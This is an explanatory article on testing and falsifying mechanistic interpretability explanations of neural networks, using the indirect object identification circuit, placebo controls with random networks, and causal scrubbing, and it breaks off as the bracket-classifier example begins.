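# Using counterexamples to falsify mechanistic explanations of model behavior

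## What a mechanistic explanation is and what would count against it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values that a training procedure repeatedly adjusts to reduce errors on data. Nobody designs how the network works by hand, so even its developers usually do not know how it produces an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this by studying the network's internals. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal parts of a network produce a behavior and what each part computes. Such a claim can seem right but be wrong, and one way to find the error is to look for a counterexample, which is an input or an intervention on the network whose result the explanation rules out.

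### The parts of a language model

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads them and adds its output to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

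Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons produce a set of weights, called the head's attention. The head uses the weights to mix the columns at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current column. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last column into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

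A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as "this token is a name". Features often don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers extract many of them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers propose carries out one task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises treating the choice among neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis too, because finding structure at one level does not show that the behavior is organized at that level.

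Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation and running the rest of the network as usual. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, which is simple but arbitrary, because later layers may depend on the part's usual level. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resampling ablation uses the part's activation on another, randomly chosen input, so later layers receive a value the part produces on a real input.

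### The running example: indirect object identification

Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test case after Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), published a circuit for it. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Those sentences are the explanation's domain, the set of inputs on which it is supposed to hold. Over 100,000 of them the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. (The audit *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, puts the model's accuracy at 79.7%. The difference probably comes largely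 from scoring, since Wang and colleagues only required "Mary" to beat "John", not every other word.)

The proposed algorithm lists the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit assigns these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

The model detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads reach the same result with the help of previous token heads, which have already recorded, at the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". The induction heads match the second "John" against that record.

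Suppression comes next, at the final word "to". Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and pass it to the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from altered sentences to separate this signal into *position* (where the repeated name first stood) and *name* (which name it was). The logit gap was close to 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, so position had more than twice the effect of name. With both inverted, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured gap was −3.16.

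Three name mover heads do the copying. They too act at "to", where they attend mostly to "Mary" and write that name toward the output. To check this, Wang and colleagues passed names through only these heads' copying weights. The right name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two further classes of head complicate the explanation. A pair of negative name mover heads attends to the same name but lowers its score, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. And when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these as backup name movers. The account explains only the attention heads and leaves the MLPs in place, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

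### Measuring the fit

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's outputs under a stated intervention. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and compared the circuit's logit gap with the full model's. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats. The two gaps differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

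An explanation can pass when judged by logit gap and fail when judged by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, because a logit gap compares only two words while KL divergence compares whole distributions. For model probabilities *P* and circuit probabilities *Q*, KL divergence is the sum over tokens of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 10% and everything else 40%, while the circuit gives 10%, 2% and 88%. Both rate "Mary" five times as probable as "John", so the logit gaps match, but the KL divergence is about 0.65 if "everything else" is treated as one token.

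### Four kinds of counterexample

Every mechanistic explanation implies that certain internal activations can be swapped for those from another input without changing the output. If such a swap does change the output, that counts against the explanation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their place in the text. If so, replacing the S-inhibition outputs with those from a sentence with a longer opening but the same distance should leave the logit gap about the same. The gap was 3.56 before the swap and 3.57 after, which is consistent with their hypothesis.

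The circuit did worse on a related test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, then knocking the same heads out of the circuit and the model should damage both equally. It did for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when a search procedure picked heads one at a time to increase the difference in damage, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit gap.

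Some counterexamples can be found without intervening on the model, because they are simply inputs in the domain on which the explanation and the model disagree. The three-step algorithm always yields the right name, but the model preferred the wrong one in 0.7% of the 100,000 sentences, or roughly 700. Each of those refutes the claim that the model follows the algorithm on *every* sentence in the domain, but not the weaker claim that it nearly always does.

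A shift of distribution takes the explanation to a new kind of input. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the opening and the sentence in which John hands something over. The algorithm now drops both names and has nothing left to output. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. So the explanation pointed to a real weakness. It does not account for the other 77%, where the model still got the name right by some means that the algorithm leaves out. (Later researchers found further inputs on which this circuit fails.)

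Finally, a rival that should do worse than the explanation may do just as well. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its logit gap differed from the model's by only 0.1, a better faithfulness score than the full circuit's. Random knockouts revealed its incompleteness more easily than the full circuit's, but the search procedure found similarly large discrepancies in both. A rival like this means that the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer the favored explanation, though it does not show that the explanation is false.

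A control experiment on an untrained network supports the same point. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper uses BERT, an older language model, with random, untrained weights. A small classifier reading the network's activations on 300 film-review sentences still predicted their sentiment with some success. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, so the same level of success on a trained network is not evidence that the trained network computes sentiment.

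### What a failure refutes and what a pass is worth

A claim that a model works a certain way on every input in a domain is false if there is one clear exception. Successful tests prove such a claim only if they cover every case. Even the IOI templates generate tens of millions of sentences, and the 26 heads in the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets that one could knock out. However, many published claims are about averages, which a single exception does not refute.

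A failed prediction also has more than one possible cause, because every test of a hypothesis relies on auxiliary assumptions about the method. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. For example, the prediction that the behavior would collapse without the name movers depended on both the circuit and the assumption that all other heads would behave as before, and the assumption was wrong. Hu and colleagues note that such self-repair varies from input to input. They compare it with research on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit.

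Researchers can save any explanation from a counterexample by blaming an auxiliary assumption, so they need separate evidence that the assumption failed. Wang and colleagues had such evidence, because they repeated their tracing after the knockout and found the replacement heads acting directly on the output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a more general check, based on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. By that standard, an explanation should include the eight backup heads only if they improve its fit by more than they increase its complexity.

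Passed tests also differ in how strongly they support an explanation. Karl Popper held that science advances by severe tests, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo later gave the idea a statistical form. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book by Mayo and Aris Spanos, discusses a version in which a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and such good agreement would have been very improbable had it been false. A test's severity depends on the error in question. The faithfulness test could not expose the omission of the backup heads, because the circuit scores better without them. Random knockouts could expose that omission, but they missed the discrepancies that the directed search found.

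Mayo's approach is to test small local claims and build up from them. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports the objection that the supporting results are less likely to all occur together than any one of them is to occur. The same concern applies to circuits. If each of seven head classes had an independent 95% chance of being described correctly, the whole account would have about a 70% chance of being correct.

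### From intuition to a definition

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying on intuition and too rarely stating hypotheses that could fail. One of their two case studies was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Earlier researchers had reset networks' weights to random values and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map. An edge detector, which uses no network, often produced a very similar one. The other case study was single neurons with appealing labels, such as the celebrated "sentiment neuron" in one text model. Ablating that neuron barely affected the model's ability to classify sentiment.

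Their remedy was to strengthen hypotheses step by step. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function cannot be falsified, because "foundation" has no measurable meaning. The claim that such neurons exist is testable, but their existence is little evidence that the network uses them. A causal version predicts that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a competing hypothesis that the network spreads the feature across many neurons, in which case removing the shared direction should do more harm than removing single neurons.

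Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, find that mechanistic work comes closer to this standard, with hypotheses that are often weakly to moderately falsifiable. Many hypotheses still fall short, since intervening on a proposed feature may shift several behaviors at once, or shift the intended behavior on some inputs but not on similar ones.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) include falsifiability in their definition of a valid explanation, which means it must make predictions that could fail. The explanation must also concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, and trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output. Falsifiability alone is not enough. For example, one could sort a model's inputs into clusters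 and predict a single output for each cluster, which would be easy to refute but would not describe a mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two senses of faithfulness. Behavioral faithfulness requires matching outputs. Two computations that give the same outputs on every input in the domain are extensionally equivalent, so no behavioral test on that domain can tell them apart, even if their inner steps differ. Explanatory faithfulness requires the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer to match the model's own. They argue that it would take miraculous luck for an explanation to match layer after layer and under intervention without being roughly true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a reason for less confidence, which is that networks often contain several pathways that each suffice for a behavior, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well.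 The IOI results give some support to that caution, since a circuit with half the heads looked as good as the full one until Wang and colleagues began removing parts. The definition of explanatory faithfulness also leaves open how close a match has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision and on a chosen metric, and they leave both choices to the researcher.

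## Stating the explanation so that it can fail

The IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit gap. That passes a threshold of 80% but fails one of 90%, so a researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the result can always choose one that the circuit passes. Researchers can also adjust the metric, the inputs, the type of ablation and the list of parts to fit the result. They can prevent most of this by writing the explanation down in testable form before they run any experiments.

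### The written plan

A plan for the IOI circuit could look like this (the 10% threshold is only an illustration):

| What the tester writes down | Entry for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| The behavior | At the final "to", the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" |
| The domain | Sentences from the 15 published templates |
| The parts involved | 26 named attention heads, with all MLPs left in place |
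| The value each part carries | For the S-inhibition heads, the position of the repeated name (and so on for each class) |
| What does not matter | The place, the object and the other 118 heads |
| The errors the model should make | None in this domain; chance performance on sentences that repeat both names, if the domain grows to include them |
| The score that counts as failure | A change of more than 10% in the average logit gap when the other 118 heads are mean-ablated |

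A tester can swap each item that supposedly doesn't matter and try an input for each predicted error. Lee and colleagues want much the same from any claim meant for debugging: a stable part, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. The threshold should depend on the use, and should be stricter for a safety argument than for exploratory research.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts the plan in mathematical form. The researcher chooses a distribution of questions about the network (such as "what would it output if we zeroed this head?"), a set of admissible explanations, and a measure *D* of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation *e* is then

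*L*(*e*) = the average, over questions *q*, of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives to *q*).

If even the best admissible explanation has a high error, the researcher is considering the wrong kind of explanation, such as one made only of attention heads when the MLPs perform the computation. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the questions are not enough to distinguish them, and the explanation is what statisticians call non-identifiable. According to the paper, a researcher can still pick questions that favor a preferred explanation. But once the choice is in writing, readers can see it and object.

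### One loose sentence, four claims

Take the sentence "the S-inhibition heads stop the model from repeating John's name". It could mean any of these:

1. Mean-ablating the four S-inhibition heads lowers the average logit gap by more than mean-ablating 95% of random sets of four heads does.
2. The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the repeated name, and nothing else in their output affects the answer.
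3. The model lists the names, drops any that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains, and the S-inhibition heads do the dropping.
4. Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit changes the average logit gap by less than 10%.

The claim that these heads matter rules out very little, because it would be true whether they carried the name, its position or something else that varies between sentences.

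The claim about position is riskier because it implies that inverting the name signal while keeping the position signal should leave the logit gap unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the gap falls from 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 with both original signals to 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 with the name signal inverted, so the claim is false as written. The formula is consistent with a weaker claim, that the heads carry the position and, to a lesser extent, the name. The loose sentence does not distinguish between the two claims.

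The claim about the algorithm covers the inner steps as well as the output, so putting the signal for "Mary is the repeated name" into a sentence that repeats John should switch the model's answer to John. On average it did, with a gap of −3.16 when both signals were inverted. But when both names occurred twice, where the algorithm implies chance performance, the model still preferred the right name 77% of the time. This result refutes the claim if the domain in the plan includes such sentences, but not if the domain is only the 15 templates.

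The claim that nothing else matters is the easiest to refute, because any of the other 118 heads could turn out to contribute. The circuit keeps 87% of the gap and loses 13%, so it fails at a threshold of 10% loss.

### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual

These claims also need different kinds of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence about language models using a three-step ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Suppose a classifier can predict refusal from the activations of some layer. This is a correlation, and something in an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal.

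Changing the activations and measuring the refusal rate is an intervention. If the rate changes, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. It may still not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. Evidence from one step does not establish a claim on the next, but Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often make such claims anyway. For example, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but papers then describe the circuit as the key mediator of the behavior.

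In the IOI case, showing that the S-inhibition heads matter requires an intervention, and its average effect over many sentences is enough. Showing that they carry position requires a correlation to establish that position can be read from their output, then an intervention to establish that later heads use it. Showing that nothing else matters requires interventions on everything outside the circuit. Testing the claim about the algorithm requires counterfactuals, because an algorithm implies what the model would have answered on a given sentence if an intermediate value had been different.

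Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specific activations, since a researcher can change one activation and rerun the model on the same sentence. It seems right for claims about concepts. To check what a model would have done "if it had represented the request as harmless", a researcher has to know which change to the activations would produce that representation and alter nothing else.

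### Why the plan should name a rival

A test supports an explanation over a rival only if the two predict different results, and it's hard to design such a test without having a rival in mind. Lee and colleagues give an example about translation into Spanish, where the model has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that activating a certain neuron makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or to men, which would mean it is only applying grammatical gender. No sentence from the training data can distinguish these explanations. Once both are written down, the obvious test is to give the model a sentence about a male nurse and see whether the neuron activates.

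Interventions can also fail to distinguish rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly when B is set to zero. So does a circuit containing only B when A is set to zero, and so does a circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, but neither is a correct explanation because the network uses both units.

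Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 breaks the tie. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B implies an output of 0 because it treats A as irrelevant, so it fails. Setting B to 1 eliminates the circuit with only A in the same way. As long as some admissible explanation is exactly right, adding tests can remove explanations from the surviving set but never add any. The intervention to add was easy to see in this toy case, but finding it in a large network, where the backup route may depend on the input, is an unsolved problem.

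Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations for a small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible sub-network on its own, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in these circuits with logic gates that matched the activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid labelings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

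Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from algorithms. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways (for instance, "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first"). The researchers took two such algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values when the neurons' values were replaced with values from other inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to place them in the network.

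As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

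The raw counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The networks are also tiny, and nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues did, however, find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. And however one counts circuits, two different algorithms passed perfectly. A perfect score for one algorithm is weak evidence until someone has tried another. Rival algorithms that give the same output for every input, like these two, are also a problem for causal scrubbing, a method based on swapping activations.

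### Limiting the mapping between algorithm and network

To test whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers have to say where the network's activations encode each of the algorithm's variables. They often look for these locations by training an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, and they assign some of those numbers to each variable. They then replace a variable's numbers with those from a run on another input, convert the list back to ordinary activations and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

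Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. Two of the assumptions do most of the work. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so the activations always contain enough information to work out what the input was. And at every layer, some setting of the activations must produce each possible output. A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input, work out what the algorithm would answer and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map is then running the algorithm, and the network may not be. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's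 variables in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps to test whether they can be found in practice, which the existence proof doesn't show. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and a simple IOI algorithm with one inner variable that records whether the names appear in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

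Restricting the map to linear functions (here, rotations and reflections) made the test informative again. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. Researchers have found features that networks store nonlinearly, and for those a linear map could reject a correct explanation. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may learn some of the task themselves.

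Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A plan that involves an alignment map should therefore fix the type of map in advance and hold back some names or templates for testing. It should also run the same procedure on an untrained network, which would have immediately exposed the 100% scores as uninformative.

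### Placebo controls

A placebo control is an analysis run where there should be nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and to *B* networks with random weights, then counts how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one. The *p*-value is (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1). If none of 20 random networks scores as well as the trained one, the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 controls can be enough to reach the usual 5% level.

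On BERT, the test was stricter than a comparison with guessing. Classifiers that predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the trained model's representations did far better than guessing at every layer, but no layer's result was statistically significant when compared with 100 randomly reinitialized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much grammatical information is already in the representations of individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The control measures what training added to that, so the other layers may still contain grammatical information.

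Different controls can isolate different sources of a result. In an experiment on a small Pythia model, the paper kept the learned word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomized all the layers above them. A linear regression on the embeddings of place names already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead of the control. So the trained layers added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Other controls shuffle the labels, which shows whether the method can fit arbitrary labels, or randomize a single block of layers.

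Sparse autoencoders also need such controls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe when each feature is active. The language model then had to use the description to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. When they instead replaced every word's embedding with fresh random noise, scores fell to near chance, so the scores did reflect some structure in the features.

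The description scores probably reflected patterns in the text. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a description of that feature can be accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words each feature responds to. They found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas features in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. A high description score is therefore good evidence about when a feature is active but poor evidence that the network learned it.

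### Comparing circuits with random circuits

For a circuit, the natural control is a random circuit in the same model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) observe that the faithfulness score reported for the IOI circuit is hard to interpret without such a reference point. They built a set of statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two were in small networks that researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. The others were the IOI circuit, a greater-than circuit (also in GPT-2 small) that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code.

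Three of the tests are strict. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the inputs. For independence, after the researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. For minimality, every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection from a random path added to the circuit.

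| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

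Two more lenient tests compare circuits directly with random ones, and the IOI circuit did much better on these. It and the greater-than circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Knocking out any of the four also did more damage than knocking out an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. This still held for all but the docstring circuit when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. So the IOI circuit is far better than chance, but it is incomplete and has unnecessary parts.

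However, the damage results depend on the type of ablation. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, knocking out the *entire* model did less damage than knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. A plan that doesn't specify the type of ablation is compatible with both results.

The strict tests also have weaknesses. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when no difference is statistically detectable, which is more likely with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences. A circuit that scored far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass, while one that always scored very slightly worse than the model would fail.

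### When several explanations are acceptable

Some researchers don't think it matters if several explanations fit. They see an explanation as a tool for predicting and controlling a model, so two that work equally well are both acceptable. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously, and point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is also sympathetic to pragmatism, but recommends that researchers report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily. It adds that researchers who judge explanations by usefulness still need placebo controls.

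The comparison with mechanics holds only if the explanations agree on every prediction that someone will rely on. Explanations that place the circuit in different parts of the network usually don't. In the toy network with two copying units, "only A" and "only B" both predict the normal output perfectly, so either is good enough for forecasting what the network will do. But "only A" also implies that removing A will turn the behavior off, which is false because B will still produce the same output. The pragmatic reply works as long as the plan lists the uses in advance and the tests include the interventions that those uses involve.

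## Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit with a few swaps that should have been harmless, one kind at a time. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps an explanation permits at the same time, choosing them at random, and measures how well the model still performs. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They wanted a single score for a whole explanation, because until then researchers had mostly invented a new check for each explanation they published.

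### What the tester writes down

The tester first draws the model as a computation graph, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow carries a result from one node to the next. A node can be a layer, an attention head or something smaller. The tester then draws a simpler graph of the model's hypothesized steps and maps each step to the node thought to perform it. If an arrow joins two steps, an arrow must also join the corresponding nodes. Nodes without a matching step count as unimportant.

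The simple graph runs on the same inputs as the model, so the tester can compute the value of every step on every input in the dataset. These values can differ in form from the model's activations; a step's value may be "yes" or "no" while the corresponding head outputs dozens of numbers. The explanation implies only that if two inputs give a step the same value, the head's outputs on those inputs are interchangeable.

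Testers can also redraw the model's graph, as long as the model's output stays the same on every input. For example, if they think a layer mostly computes some simple function *f*(*x*), they can split the layer's output into *f*(*x*) and a remainder (the output minus *f*(*x*)), and map a step of the explanation only to *f*(*x*). The explanation then implies that the remainder is unimportant. Swapping in the remainder from another input will hurt the model's performance if the model uses something that *f* misses.

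### A case small enough to work by hand

"Causal Scrubbing: a method for rigorously testing interpretability hypotheses" illustrates the method with a function of three numbers. Node A reads the first number, B the second and C the third, and node D combines their outputs into an answer. The proposed explanation is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D answers "yes" if either is, and C has no role.

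The model answers "yes" on the input (5, 6, 7). A second input, (8, 0, 4), also has a first number above 3, so the explanation implies that A's outputs on the two inputs are interchangeable. If the tester runs the model on (5, 6, 7) with A's output from (8, 0, 4), the answer should still be "yes". The tester cannot take B's output from (8, 0, 4), because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. It has to come from an input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2). C's output can come from any input, so D can receive C's output for 4 instead of its output for 7.

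Suppose the explanation is wrong, and the model actually adds the first two numbers and answers "yes" if the total is above 6. On (8, 1, 7) it answers "yes", as the explanation predicts. But the explanation permits taking A's output from (4, 2, 5), since 4 is also above 3. D then receives 4 and 1, which add up to 5, and the answer changes to "no". The swap therefore produces a counterexample even though the explanation correctly predicted the model's answer on the original input.

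### The algorithm

The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

```
scrub(step, x):
    node = the model's node for this step
    if node is the input: return x
    r = a random input from the dataset
    for each node p that feeds into node:
        if the explanation has no arrow from p to this step:
            value[p] = p's normal output on r
        else:
            y = a random input with the same value as x at p's step
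            value[p] = scrub(p's step, y)
    return the output that node computes from value
```

To score an explanation, the tester picks an input *x*, runs `scrub` on the output step, and calculates the loss by comparing the result with the correct answer for *x*. The scrubbed loss is the average over many choices of *x*. For (5, 6, 7), D might receive A's output from (8, 0, 4), B's from (1, 9, 2) and C's from (2, 2, 9). The tester uses (5, 6, 7) only to determine the correct answer and the allowed replacements, so the model never has to process it.

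In a deeper graph, the same thing happens at every level. A's replacement output would come from nodes running on several further inputs, each matching (8, 0, 4) in the relevant way. If one node feeds two later nodes, the algorithm computes it twice, on different inputs. In effect, it turns the graph into a tree with a separate copy of each node for every path from it to the output. The tester can then state that a head matters to one later head but not to another. However, the number of paths, and so the running time, can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

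Causal scrubbing can't test some claims because the dataset contains no other matching input to swap in. Redwood Research gives the example of a claim about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317. The dataset probably contains only one such text. The basic algorithm also requires values to match exactly. If a node supposedly encodes a continuous quantity, the algorithm will not swap in an activation from an input where the quantity is almost the same.

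### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation because its developers had three objections to zero and mean ablation. One is that both can give later layers a value they never receive in normal use. For instance, if a component's outputs form a ring, their average lies in the middle, where there are no actual outputs.

Mean ablation can also have an arbitrary effect on the score. Suppose a model estimates prices, and the average activation of some irrelevant part happens to push the estimates up. Mean ablation will then look harmful on inputs where the estimate was already too high and helpful where it was too low.

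The third objection is that a constant value removes variation that the model may depend on. A model might normally rely on one part but have a backup that takes over when that part outputs zero. Zero ablation activates the backup, so the part looks irrelevant. Resampling ablation makes the part pass on information about the wrong input while the backup stays off, so performance falls.

Real replacements also let the tester choose which information to disturb. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 35-", which it continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added noise to the number in the prompt and fed the result to one attention head, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they used a different number instead, the rate stayed at 88.0%. They suspect that the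 head helps the model recognize that a number precedes the hyphen, whatever the number is. The noise disrupted this recognition, while the swap tested only whether the head passes on *which* number it is.

### Loss recovered

The scrubbed loss needs a scale. For a classifier, the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes are very costly. Chan and colleagues define

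loss recovered = (*L*(random) − *L*(scrubbed)) / (*L*(random) − *L*(model)),

where *L*(model) is the original model's loss and *L*(random) is its loss after someone shuffles the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. A score of 0% means that the model did as badly as if its outputs had nothing to do with its inputs. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't really a fraction.

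### Testing a bracket classifier

The researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. On random strings, it is right 99.99% of the time, with a loss of 0.0003.

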